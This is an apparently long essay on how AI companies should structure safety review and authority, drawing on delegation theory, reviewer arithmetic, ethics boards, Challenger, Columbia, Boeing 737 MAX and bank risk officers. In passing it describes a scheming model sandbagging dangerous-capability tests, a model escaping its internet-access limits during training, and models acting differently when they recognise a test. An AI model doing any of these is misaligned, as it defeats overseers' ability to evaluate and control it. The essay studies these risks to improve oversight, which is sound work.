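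Real testers have other motives, and many would keep reading records out of professional pride or fear of what they might find. The model is probably more accurate about an optional extra week of work than about tests that are part of someone's job.

It also doesn't imply that executives should leave their staff alone. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, such as checks for embezzlement, where everybody knows beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. A chief executive can safely check whether the tester ran the tests she promised and whether the research leader handed over all the records. He should be slower to overrule them on what an odd failure means.

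Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote to the same paper that delegation can reduce a subordinate's effort if she already has an option that suits her well enough and hurts her superior. For a safety official with a veto, this option may be to refuse. If people will blame her for an accident but not for a delay, she can protect herself by refusing without investigating. Aghion and Tirole suggest excluding the bad option beforehand or making the veto conditional. For example, a company might let a safety veto lapse after two weeks unless the official has said what evidence would satisfy her.

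Authority also affects what people tell each other. In the model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from her superior's is better off keeping her early findings to herself, because they would help him learn enough to overrule her. If she holds the decision right, she loses nothing by sharing them. But when the two largely agree and communicating takes effort, she may tell him more as a subordinate than she would if she held the decision right. An executive's safety staff may therefore have more to report than they tell him.

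A company could instead follow Jensen and Meckling and give the decision to whoever has the knowledge, but in a release several people each have part of that knowledge. The tester knows what the failures look like, the research leader knows how his team built the environment, and the chief executive knows the state of the company. This favours dividing the decision. The tester could have the right to say whether the three runs remain unexplained and to extend the tests until somebody explains them, while the chief executive decides what to offer customers in the meantime. If the tester made the whole release decision, she would lack much of the relevant knowledge, which was also the problem with leaving it to the chief executive.

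### Two reviewers in numbers

Joint approval catches more unsafe models than a single reviewer, but it also blocks more safe ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed this trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* for organisations that choose among good and bad projects. In their model, reviewers share the same goal but make mistakes, and each reports only a yes or a no. If each of n independent reviewers passes a project with probability p, and acceptance requires at least k approvals, the probability of acceptance is the sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n.

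Suppose, for illustration, that 95 out of 100 models are safe and 5 are unsafe, and that each reviewer passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Two independent reviewers would both pass a safe model 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and an unsafe one 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

| Approval needed from | Safe models released, out of 95 | Unsafe models released, out of 5 |
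|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.5 | 1.0 |
| Either of two | 94.05 | 1.8 |
| Both of two | 76.95 | 0.2 |
| Any two of three | 92.34 | 0.52 |
| All three | 69.26 | 0.04 |

Joint approval by two reviewers prevents 0.8 more unsafe releases than review by one, but it also blocks 8.55 more safe models. It is therefore worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than about 10.7 times (8.55 ÷ 0.8) as much harm as blocking a safe model.

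The ratio is surely far higher than that for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, particularly because a wrongful block usually only delays a release. It is probably lower for an update that sometimes gives poor cooking advice. A company that requires two signatures for everything therefore scrutinizes some decisions more than it needs to, and its staff may learn to sign without reading.

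The case for joint approval depends heavily on the proportion of models that are unsafe. If 1 in 100 is unsafe, joint approval is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is at least about 56 times as bad as a wrongful block. If 20 in 100 are unsafe, that threshold falls to 2.25 times. People who disagree about joint approval may be disagreeing about this proportion, which nobody knows for the next generation of models.

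Review also takes time and effort. In Sah and Stiglitz's committees, everyone looks at every project, while in their hierarchies the second reviewer sees only the projects the first has passed. In the example, that is 86.5 out of 100. If the burden of each of those second reviews is a twentieth of the loss from a wrongful block, the threshold rises from 10.7 to about 16.

A third reviewer may be a better use of the money. A company that requires approval from any two of three reviewers would release more safe models and fewer unsafe ones than a company that relies on a single reviewer. Requiring two reviewers to both approve is stricter, but it is better than two out of three only if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 48 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. A majority of independent reviewers is therefore better for a wide range of dangers, though unanimity is better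 for the gravest.

Adding people can also weaken scrutiny. Sah and Stiglitz show that if a committee grows while the number of approvals it needs stays the same, it accepts more projects, including bad ones. The required number should rise too, but by less than the number of new members. Google DeepMind's framework lists three councils joined by "and/or", without specifying how many must approve. If three independent councils judged as these reviewers do, they would let through 48.8 per cent of unsafe models when any one approval was enough and 0.8 per cent when all three had to approve.

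### When both reviewers make the same mistake

All these gains assume that the reviewers err independently. If the second always makes the same mistakes as the first, the two together approve 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the same as one reviewer alone, and the company gains nothing by paying for the second review.

If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, joint approval stops 0.4 unsafe models instead of 0.8, and wrongly blocks about 4.3 safe ones instead of 8.55. Both numbers halve, so the threshold stays at 10.7 if we ignore the resources the extra review uses.

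The result is worse if the reviewers share mistakes only about unsafe models. They might raise different objections to harmless behaviour but overlook the same unfamiliar danger. Joint approval would then block 8.55 more safe models without blocking any more unsafe ones. Reviewers who read the same test report could easily share mistakes in this way. Stix and colleagues discuss a particularly bad case, in which a model that secretly pursues its own goals deliberately does badly in tests for dangerous abilities. Everyone who relied on those tests would make the same mistake, however many approvals the company required. A second reviewer who has run different tests or read the raw records is more useful than one who is simply from another department.

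Reviewers may also become less careful because there are two of them. Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 calculations mostly hold each person's accuracy fixed, but their 1986 paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had already argued that an organisation's structure influences both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine. Schuett and colleagues worry that other teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. In the example, the whole benefit of a second reviewer would disappear if carelessness led each reviewer to pass 45 per cent of unsafe models, because the two together would then pass about 20 per cent, the same as one careful reviewer.

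### When deference is warranted

A reviewer's objection deserves weight only if she objects to unsafe models more often than to safe ones. A reviewer who approved half of the unsafe models and half of the safe ones would contribute nothing, however senior or sincere she was. Relevant knowledge is therefore the first requirement, and it covers fewer questions than a job title suggests. The tester has spent ten days with the records, so her colleagues have strong reason to defer to her on whether the three runs look strange. They have much less reason to defer to her on whether a foreign intelligence service would exploit the behaviour, and none on how long customers will wait.

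The company also needs a record of predictions that it can check. Before each release, the tester, the research leader and the commercial manager could write down what they expect to happen, with probabilities, and the company could later compare this with what happened. But if the company never releases a model, nobody finds out whether it would have harmed customers, and a reviewer who blocks every model will never be recorded as having approved a harmful one. One partial solution is to give reviewers test cases whose answer is already known, such as models in which colleagues have planted a fault, alongside ordinary ones. This measures how often reviewers miss faults and how often they block sound models, but only for faults that someone thought of planting.

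Independence matters partly because of the arithmetic above and partly because people shade their judgements to suit whoever decides their pay and promotion. Other industries have learned a good deal about protecting against this. The chief executive should ask whether the tester or the research leader would have reached a different view if the launch had been nobody's priority.

A company will rarely have all of this when it begins. If its safety staff have relevant knowledge but no record yet, requiring decision-makers to answer their advice in writing is a reasonable start, because the staff's predictions and the written answers gradually become a record. Staff who turn out to be right could then get a veto over the kinds of decision they have been right about. This process is too slow for severe and irreversible harms, because the first useful evidence might be a disaster. In those cases,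 the argument for a veto or a rule fixed in advance has to rest on how much harm an unsafe release could do.

### Worriers and optimists

A common objection to giving safety staff more power is that safety work attracts worried people. People who think AI is fairly harmless seldom apply for jobs looking for its dangers, and a department set up to find hazards has little reason to report that there are none. If so, part of what looks like expertise may be a tendency to worry, and a veto would give people with that tendency control of the company.

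The reply is that launch teams attract optimists. People join them because they believe in the product, and the company promotes those who deliver it. Schuett and colleagues similarly observe that management's reports might be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so a board should compare several sources. They expect internal auditors and outside assessors to be the most objective.

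Both points may be true, and the reply does not fully answer the objection. The research leader's optimism doesn't make the tester's worries more accurate. But a person can be both biased and informative, and people can correct for a bias if they know its direction.

In another invented example with two reviewers, the worrier passes 70 per cent of safe models and 5 per cent of unsafe ones, while the optimist passes 98 per cent and 40 per cent. Before either gives a verdict, the probability that a model is unsafe is 5 per cent. It rises to about 14 per cent if the worrier says "stop" and to about 61 per cent if the optimist does. The worrier's approval lowers it to roughly 0.4 per cent, and the optimist's only to 2.1 per cent.

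The chief executive should therefore give most weight to people when they speak against their usual inclination. If the research leader admits on Wednesday that he can't explain the three runs either, that is stronger evidence than another warning from the tester. Still, the tester's "stop" has nearly tripled the estimated probability that the model is unsafe, to 14 per cent. That is enough to justify stopping if an unsafe release would do more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful block. An executive who dismisses her because she always worries has to show that she objects to unsafe models no more often than to safe ones. Her past decisions on the planted faults would help to test this.

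### Boards whose decisions bind

Proposals for special review boards raise the question of what happens when the company disagrees with the board. Schuett and colleagues define an "ethics board" as any collective body meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. They list tasks for such boards that range from interpreting the company's principles to overseeing releases, and they distinguish internal boards, made up of employees, from external ones that work under a contract.

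An internal board gets information more easily and understands how the company works. But its decisions are very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make legally binding, and senior management can disband it. An external board can have binding powers if both sides agree to them in the contract. Even then, it can't physically make the company comply, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. A company might accept that liability if the launch were large enough.

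A contract can also say when the company may override the ethics board. Schuett and colleagues suggest, for example, that the company's directors could do so with the same voting majority that the ethics board reached. A nine-to-one vote against a release would then be harder to override than a six-to-four vote.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can reverse decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. This is a much smaller power than being able to stop the release of an AI model. A wrong decision about a post is usually minor and reversible, so Meta gave up less control than it might seem. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a more powerful board because it would weaken their control, and they note that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer.

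Boards without binding powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing their views or resigning. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. The resignations made the disagreement public but effectively ended the board. Members can resign only once, and doing so removes the people who objected.

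Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a large majority or a high minimum attendance can bias a board towards inaction. If the board fails to agree, the model is released when a vote is needed to block it, but held back when a vote is needed to approve it. A board also can't respond to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks it to. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, which would be far too few for a developer that releases several models in that time.

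Stix and colleagues want binding decisions earlier, before the company's own staff start using a model. An Internal Deployment Team of employees would test the model, set up restrictions on its use and write a report. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then make the final decision on whether the model could be used, by whom and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of independent outside experts, because employees would have more conflicts of interest. For systems that affect national security, they suggest that government officials could sit on the board instead.

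The proposal formally gives the board the final say, through a company document called an oversight framework. On Schuett and colleagues' analysis, the framework would probably not legally bind the company unless the company also signed a contract. Stix and colleagues caution that an external board is not infallible if others have the authority to disband or overrule it, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board as evidence. Government officials would be harder to dismiss, but a company might be slower to share information with them.

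The board would also begin with a report from the team whose work it was judging. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, a board with only that report would usually approve whatever the team recommended. Stix and colleagues therefore give the board ways to gather its own information. It could examine how staff use the AI model each day, audit who has access (especially after a near miss), and require an outside assessment before it decides. An independent board that only met for an afternoon and read a summary would be in much the same position as the chief executive on Wednesday evening.

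## Making safety staff independent: evidence from spaceflight, aircraft and banking

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Mint reports that he called for two urgent changes. The first is for AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise that other fields already have. The second is to develop new science, before building much more capable systems, to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

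Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that in more than three years at OpenAI, Robinson had not, to his knowledge, met a colleague with professional experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial collapses. A nuclear plant has layers of protection and backup systems because its designers assume that equipment will fail and people will make mistakes. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding the problems and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argues that this makes occasional failures almost certain, and that they will get worse as models become more capable. He cites a training run in which a model got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, which it was supposed to do.

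Robinson helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. But Business Today quotes him as wanting to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws", and he mostly blames the culture. He and his colleagues were so busy moving from one launch to the next that they hardly had time to consider larger changes.

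OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The first claim has some support, since the company had put a major training run on hold that August. But the reply does not address Robinson's point about who the company hires, or his complaint that the launch schedule leaves no time for anything else.

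Older industries know a lot about redundancy and testing, and they have also had to decide, usually after people died, who their safety staff should report to.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, allowing hot gas to escape. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had been worried about the joints for months. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center that unless the company dedicated a team to the problem, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

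The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the day before the launch. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit (about −8 °C), far below anything they had data for. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, told them to involve Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering. McDonald wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

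The first teleconference with NASA began at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, took Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that the right people should look into. Lovingood advised him to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from another NASA centre. Reinartz did not, and he later confirmed to the Commission that the decision was his own.

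In a second teleconference that evening, Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53 °F (about 12 °C). Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's staff left the line to confer. McDonald had brought the right person into the discussion, but Lund's title did not protect him from pressure by his boss. Jerry Mason, the general manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then joined three other managers in reversing the recommendation, although the engineers still objected.

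The people who approved the launch the next morning knew nothing about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

NASA's safety staff played no part in this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported, in its chapter on the "silent safety program", that nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety units reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety overall, but on his staff of 20, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's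 reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

NASA needed to do more than change the reporting lines, because the safety staff had also missed things that independence would not have revealed to them. Only one O-ring in this type of joint had shown damage or a leak in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight on, more than half the missions had such a problem. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, Wiley Bunn, admitted that his staff had the data and that the trend "jumps off the page" once somebody assembles it, but nobody had. Most of the paperwork also still described the joint as having a working backup seal more than three years after NASA had stopped classifying it that way.

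A safety official who is independent of a project can still give up the information he needs to check it. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring the centres to report most flight safety problems to the managers of the shuttle programme. The change came from the safety director at the Johnson Space Center, who did not work for the people developing the boosters. He later explained that he had been trying to streamline the system.

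### How engineers get used to a fault

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a more troubling conclusion than the Commission. She argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives or break NASA's rules. When O-rings came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, found an explanation and judged that the margin of safety was still sufficient. The next flight then returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. Over several years, they came to accept damage that the original design did not allow at all, a process Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance".

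Thiokol's engineers took part in this process and had recommended going ahead with earlier flights. On the evening before the launch, they were asking NASA to reject a risk they had helped it accept, and their new evidence was thin. The worst leak of hot gas had occurred on the coldest launch, at 53 °F, but gas had also leaked at 75 °F. NASA's engineers usually demanded numbers, and Boisjoly could not calculate how much worse the seal would perform in the cold.

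If Vaughan is right, the people closest to the joint had gradually grown used to the damage, so braver or more senior engineers would not have been enough. Someone who had not taken part in the earlier decisions might have found the damage more alarming. This is a better argument for independence than the suspicion that managers are reckless, and it applies just as well to a company of conscientious people. At the invented AI company, the test environment has leaked before and nothing terrible happened, so the research leader may sincerely regard another leak as routine.

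### What the Columbia investigators asked for

The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of the programmes it oversaw, with a head who reported directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created the office and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. But safety staff at the centres still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

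On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not obtain any. This time, safety representatives attended the mission management meetings, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that they were passive and gave worried engineers no other way to be heard.

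The Board also found that managers had reversed the burden of proof by expecting the engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although the engineers needed the pictures to do that. The programme was under heavy pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

The Board therefore wanted to take some decisions away from the people responsible for the schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would receive its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

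A programme manager who can waive a safety requirement to meet a launch date has to weigh a remote possibility of disaster against a certain and visible delay. Even an honest manager may grant a long series of exceptions that each seem reasonable on their own. Before the Challenger accident, the booster manager at Marshall placed a formal safety constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. An authority that gains nothing from the launch has less reason to grant such exceptions. But it also has less reason to care about the launch, so the Board left the programme manager in charge of everything else.

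### What NASA did next

In 2005, NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer and made named experts responsible for particular technical standards. It revised the arrangement the following year. Engineers with this authority now work alongside projects at the NASA centres, but their reporting line and funding are separate from the projects'. A project manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their formal agreement, and people who disagree can take the matter as far as the NASA administrator.

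In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because of the risk that more foam would come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision without appealing further, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

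This process was much better than the one on the night before the Challenger launch, although both ended in a decision to launch. The person who decided knew who objected and why, and the objectors could accept his reasons. The safe return does not prove that he was right, just as the earlier flights with damaged O-rings did not prove that the seals were sound.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the reform. The shuttle had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the probability of 22 flights without a loss would have been (111/113)²², or about 68 per cent. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so even a clear improvement could not have been credited to the technical authority alone.

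### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows manufacturers' employees to examine aircraft designs and approve some of them on its behalf, so these employees answer to both the agency and their employer. Boeing calls them authorized representatives. They often know the aircraft better than the FAA's own staff, and in 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all this work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

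Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, concluded that the use of authorized representatives created conflicts of interest. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. The committee found that several authorized representatives knew this and did not tell the FAA.

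It also published figures from a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, two years before the first crash. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not show how often the pressure changed an approval, and respondents may have differed from non-respondents. But if nearly three in ten were afraid to report pressure, a company that counted only formal complaints would underestimate it.

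Moving the work to the FAA might not have solved the problem. The same committee described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists, including one over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables. A separate committee appointed by the US transport secretary reported in January 2020 that it had no reason to think the FAA would have reached a different result by doing the certification itself. That committee may have been too generous, but both reports weaken the idea that employing experts outside the company is enough to make them effective.

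Congress kept the system and tried to protect the people in it. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers appoint and required it to assign its own advisers to the appointees. It also allowed penalties for company supervisors who interfere with the appointees' work.

### Banks and their risk officers

Studies of banks are much less detailed than accident reports, but they cover many more organisations and can compare those that came through a crisis well with those that did not. Large banks usually have a chief risk officer, who monitors how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades and is supposed to restrain the people who make them.

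Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They rated the strength and independence of each bank's risk management using an index of factors, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was compared with other executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Their main measure of risk was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year.

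Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. The pattern also appeared over the whole period. A stronger risk function still tended to precede lower tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes fixed differences between banks. The size of the effect is hard to apply to other settings because the index has no natural unit. The index also doesn't isolate independence, since a bank could score well because its risk officer was highly paid.

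Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) came closer to testing the reporting line itself in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They studied American banks between July 2007 and December 2008, including whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or the chief executive. Banks where the officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher returns on equity, and their shares lost less. The usual signs of good governance, such as a high proportion of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

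That last finding fits Schuett and colleagues' view that directors need an independent ally inside the company. Another explanation is that directors who served the shareholders faithfully had encouraged the bank to take profitable risks before the crisis. An AI company's directors could also encourage profitable risks to serve its shareholders.

### How much of this applies to AI

An obvious weakness of the bank studies is that cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, which could make the officers look more effective than they are. Suppose that 50 cautious banks each lose 20 per cent of their value in a crisis and 50 bold ones each lose 40 per cent. Forty of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, but the officers have no effect on losses. The banks with strong officers will still lose 24 per cent on average, and the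 others 36 per cent. A researcher who could not observe caution directly would find an apparent benefit of 12 percentage points from having a strong officer.

Comparing a bank with itself over time can show the effect of a stronger risk officer only if the bank's caution otherwise stays the same. A new chief executive might appoint a stronger risk officer and cut back on risky lending in the same year, in which case the officer may not be the reason for the cut. The same problem would apply to AI companies. If Anthropic or OpenAI made its safety staff more independent and then had fewer incidents, a recent scare at the company might have caused both.

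Accident investigations have a different problem, which is that they examine only projects that failed. Marshall's safety staff reported to the head of hardware development, which looks damning after Challenger, but the shuttle had flown 24 times before that without losing a crew. Some projects elsewhere with equally poor reporting lines have presumably never had an accident. To know how much the arrangement raised the risk, one would need to count the safe flights and projects too. The Rogers Commission did contrast the weak safety programme of 1986 with the extensive one of the Apollo years, but three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, so the comparison favours the older system less than it first appears to.

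The accidents are still useful as evidence of how an objection can be withdrawn or never passed on. The investigators had testimony, memos and the exact times of calls, which no bank study has. These records show that Reinartz decided not to inform Aldrich, and that Lund changed his vote after his boss spoke to him. Neither event depended on anything specific to rockets, and staff at an AI company could do the same things.

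A harder problem is that AI has few settled engineering standards. The Columbia investigators wanted their technical authority to control exceptions to the shuttle's requirements, a role that depends on having requirements. Thiokol's engineers could at least point to the lowest temperature for which they had data, but nobody has established how many unexplained escapes in 400 runs an AI company should tolerate. According to Globes, Robinson himself says that the industry has no complete working definition of how a safe model should behave, and that models may recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. An expert from the nuclear industry could tell OpenAI a great deal about backup systems, but not which motives a model has. This limits how much Robinson's first proposal can achieve without the second.

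The lack of standards gives people more room to interpret a result in the way that suits them, which makes independence more necessary. It also makes independence less effective, because a safety official who cannot point to a broken rule can only offer her own judgement against the research leader's, and the chief executive can call that a difference of opinion.

However, much safety work at AI companies resembles ordinary engineering. Someone has to check that the monitoring is switched on, that the stop command works, and that the network limits in the test environment match the diagram. The automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI is an example, as are the safeguards that Anthropic accidentally disabled through incorrect settings, which Robinson also mentions. Someone from aviation could write requirements for these checks now, and a separate authority could refuse exceptions to them,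 without settling any question about a model's inner goals. Robinson's complaint that the laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear plants, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, is most convincing for this kind of work.

### The case for working inside research teams

Separate safety departments tend to lose touch with the technology. The Rogers Commission found that the Johnson Space Center had many safety engineers but lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware, which limited its oversight of the boosters. Knowledge of AI models becomes outdated faster than knowledge of booster joints, so an independent tester who spends a year in a different building, reading reports about models that other people trained, may have nothing useful to say. The best researchers may also avoid a department that only checks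 other people's work. A separate team is also easy to remove. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control very advanced AI, almost immediately after its two leaders left in 2024, as Lawfare recounts.

Safety staff who work inside a research team know what is going on before anyone writes a report. In the invented case, the tester might have heard in the first week that her colleagues were building the test environment in a hurry. She could have asked them to fix it then, which would have taken a couple of days instead of two weeks at the end. She would have known which records to ask for, and the research leader would have found it harder to tell her she had misunderstood the system. She could also have influenced the design, whereas separate reviewers usually arrive after the main choices have been made and can only object to them.

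The drawback is that the tester might get used to whatever the team is used to. This happened to the engineers Vaughan studied, who were excellent and worked with the joint all the time. The tester would also have lunch with the people whose launch she might have to delay, and if the research leader wrote her performance review, she would face much the same difficulty as Boeing's authorized representatives.

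Whether a company hears about a safety problem depends on how likely someone is to notice it and how likely they are to report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an embedded tester notices 80 per cent of serious problems but reports only half of those, because her boss wants to launch. The company then hears about 40 per cent. A tester in a separate department reports 90 per cent of what she notices, but notices only 40 per cent, so the company hears about 36 per cent. If the company protected the embedded tester well enough that she reported 80 per cent of what she noticed, it would hear about 64 per cent.

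This is roughly what NASA attempted after 2006, and it is probably the best model for an AI company to adapt. A company can decide where someone works separately from whom they answer to. The tester could sit with the research team and read its records every day, while the head of safety hired her, assigned her work and judged her performance. The research leader could complain about her work but could not move her off the project. A manager in a separate reporting line might know too little to judge her technical work, so he would need to ask the researchers about it, preferably when no launch was imminent.

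A safety specialist embedded in a research team could still gradually accept the team's assumptions, even if she were protected from the research leader. For the most serious decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, the company would also want someone who had not followed the project to read the raw records. It could also move embedded staff to another team every year or two, but each move would lose some of the knowledge that was the reason for embedding them. A small company may not have enough qualified people to do either, and would then have to borrow a reviewer from outside or accept that nobody will see the work with fresh eyes.

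Some kinds of safety work need more protection than others. A researcher who is developing a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests benefits from being part of the team and doesn't decide whether a model is released. The person who judges whether those refusals are reliable enough for release should not be the one who built them, for the same reason that Marshall's head of hardware development should not have supervised the man who checked the hardware. In a team of five, one person can easily end up doing both jobs without anybody noticing. The company can check for this by asking whether the person judging the safeguard would have to admit to a mistake if it failed its test.

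## Compute, staff and testing time for safety work

A tester who has a veto and an independent boss can still miss problems if she runs out of time. To find problems, safety staff need computing power for experiments, engineers who can build tests and interpret the results, access to the model in nearly its final form, and enough time to use them.

The invented tester saw three escapes in 400 runs over ten days, or 40 runs a day. If the true rate is 3 in 400, the probability of seeing at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (397/400)ⁿ, which is about 95 per cent for 400 runs but only 53 per cent for 100. With two and a half days instead of ten, she would have had about a 47 per cent chance of seeing no escapes, in which case everyone at the company could have honestly believed that the model stayed within its limits.

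Rarer faults take far more work to find. A 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 runs. Reading the records at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Automated monitors can do most of the reading, but they also use computing power. Extra chips can't shorten every test, because a task that takes an agent four days still takes four days however many copies run in parallel.

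The best equipment for safety testing is also what the research leader wants for the next model. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment and reach the internet. These tests use computing time that other projects could have used, so it matters a great deal who allocates it.

### Twenty per cent for Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher there, led the team. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

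The team never got anything close to that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, was much smaller. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

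It was never clear how much OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said that the company gave the team no way of calculating the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so its value as a share of the company's total would fall as the company grew. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year and doubled this every year:

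| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise. Most people who read the announcement probably had the top left-hand figure in mind.

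Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also said he had disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

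Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes. They wanted to emphasise rigorous testing of models already in development over theoretical ways of making future models safe. That is a defensible view of which safety research to fund, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20 per cent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

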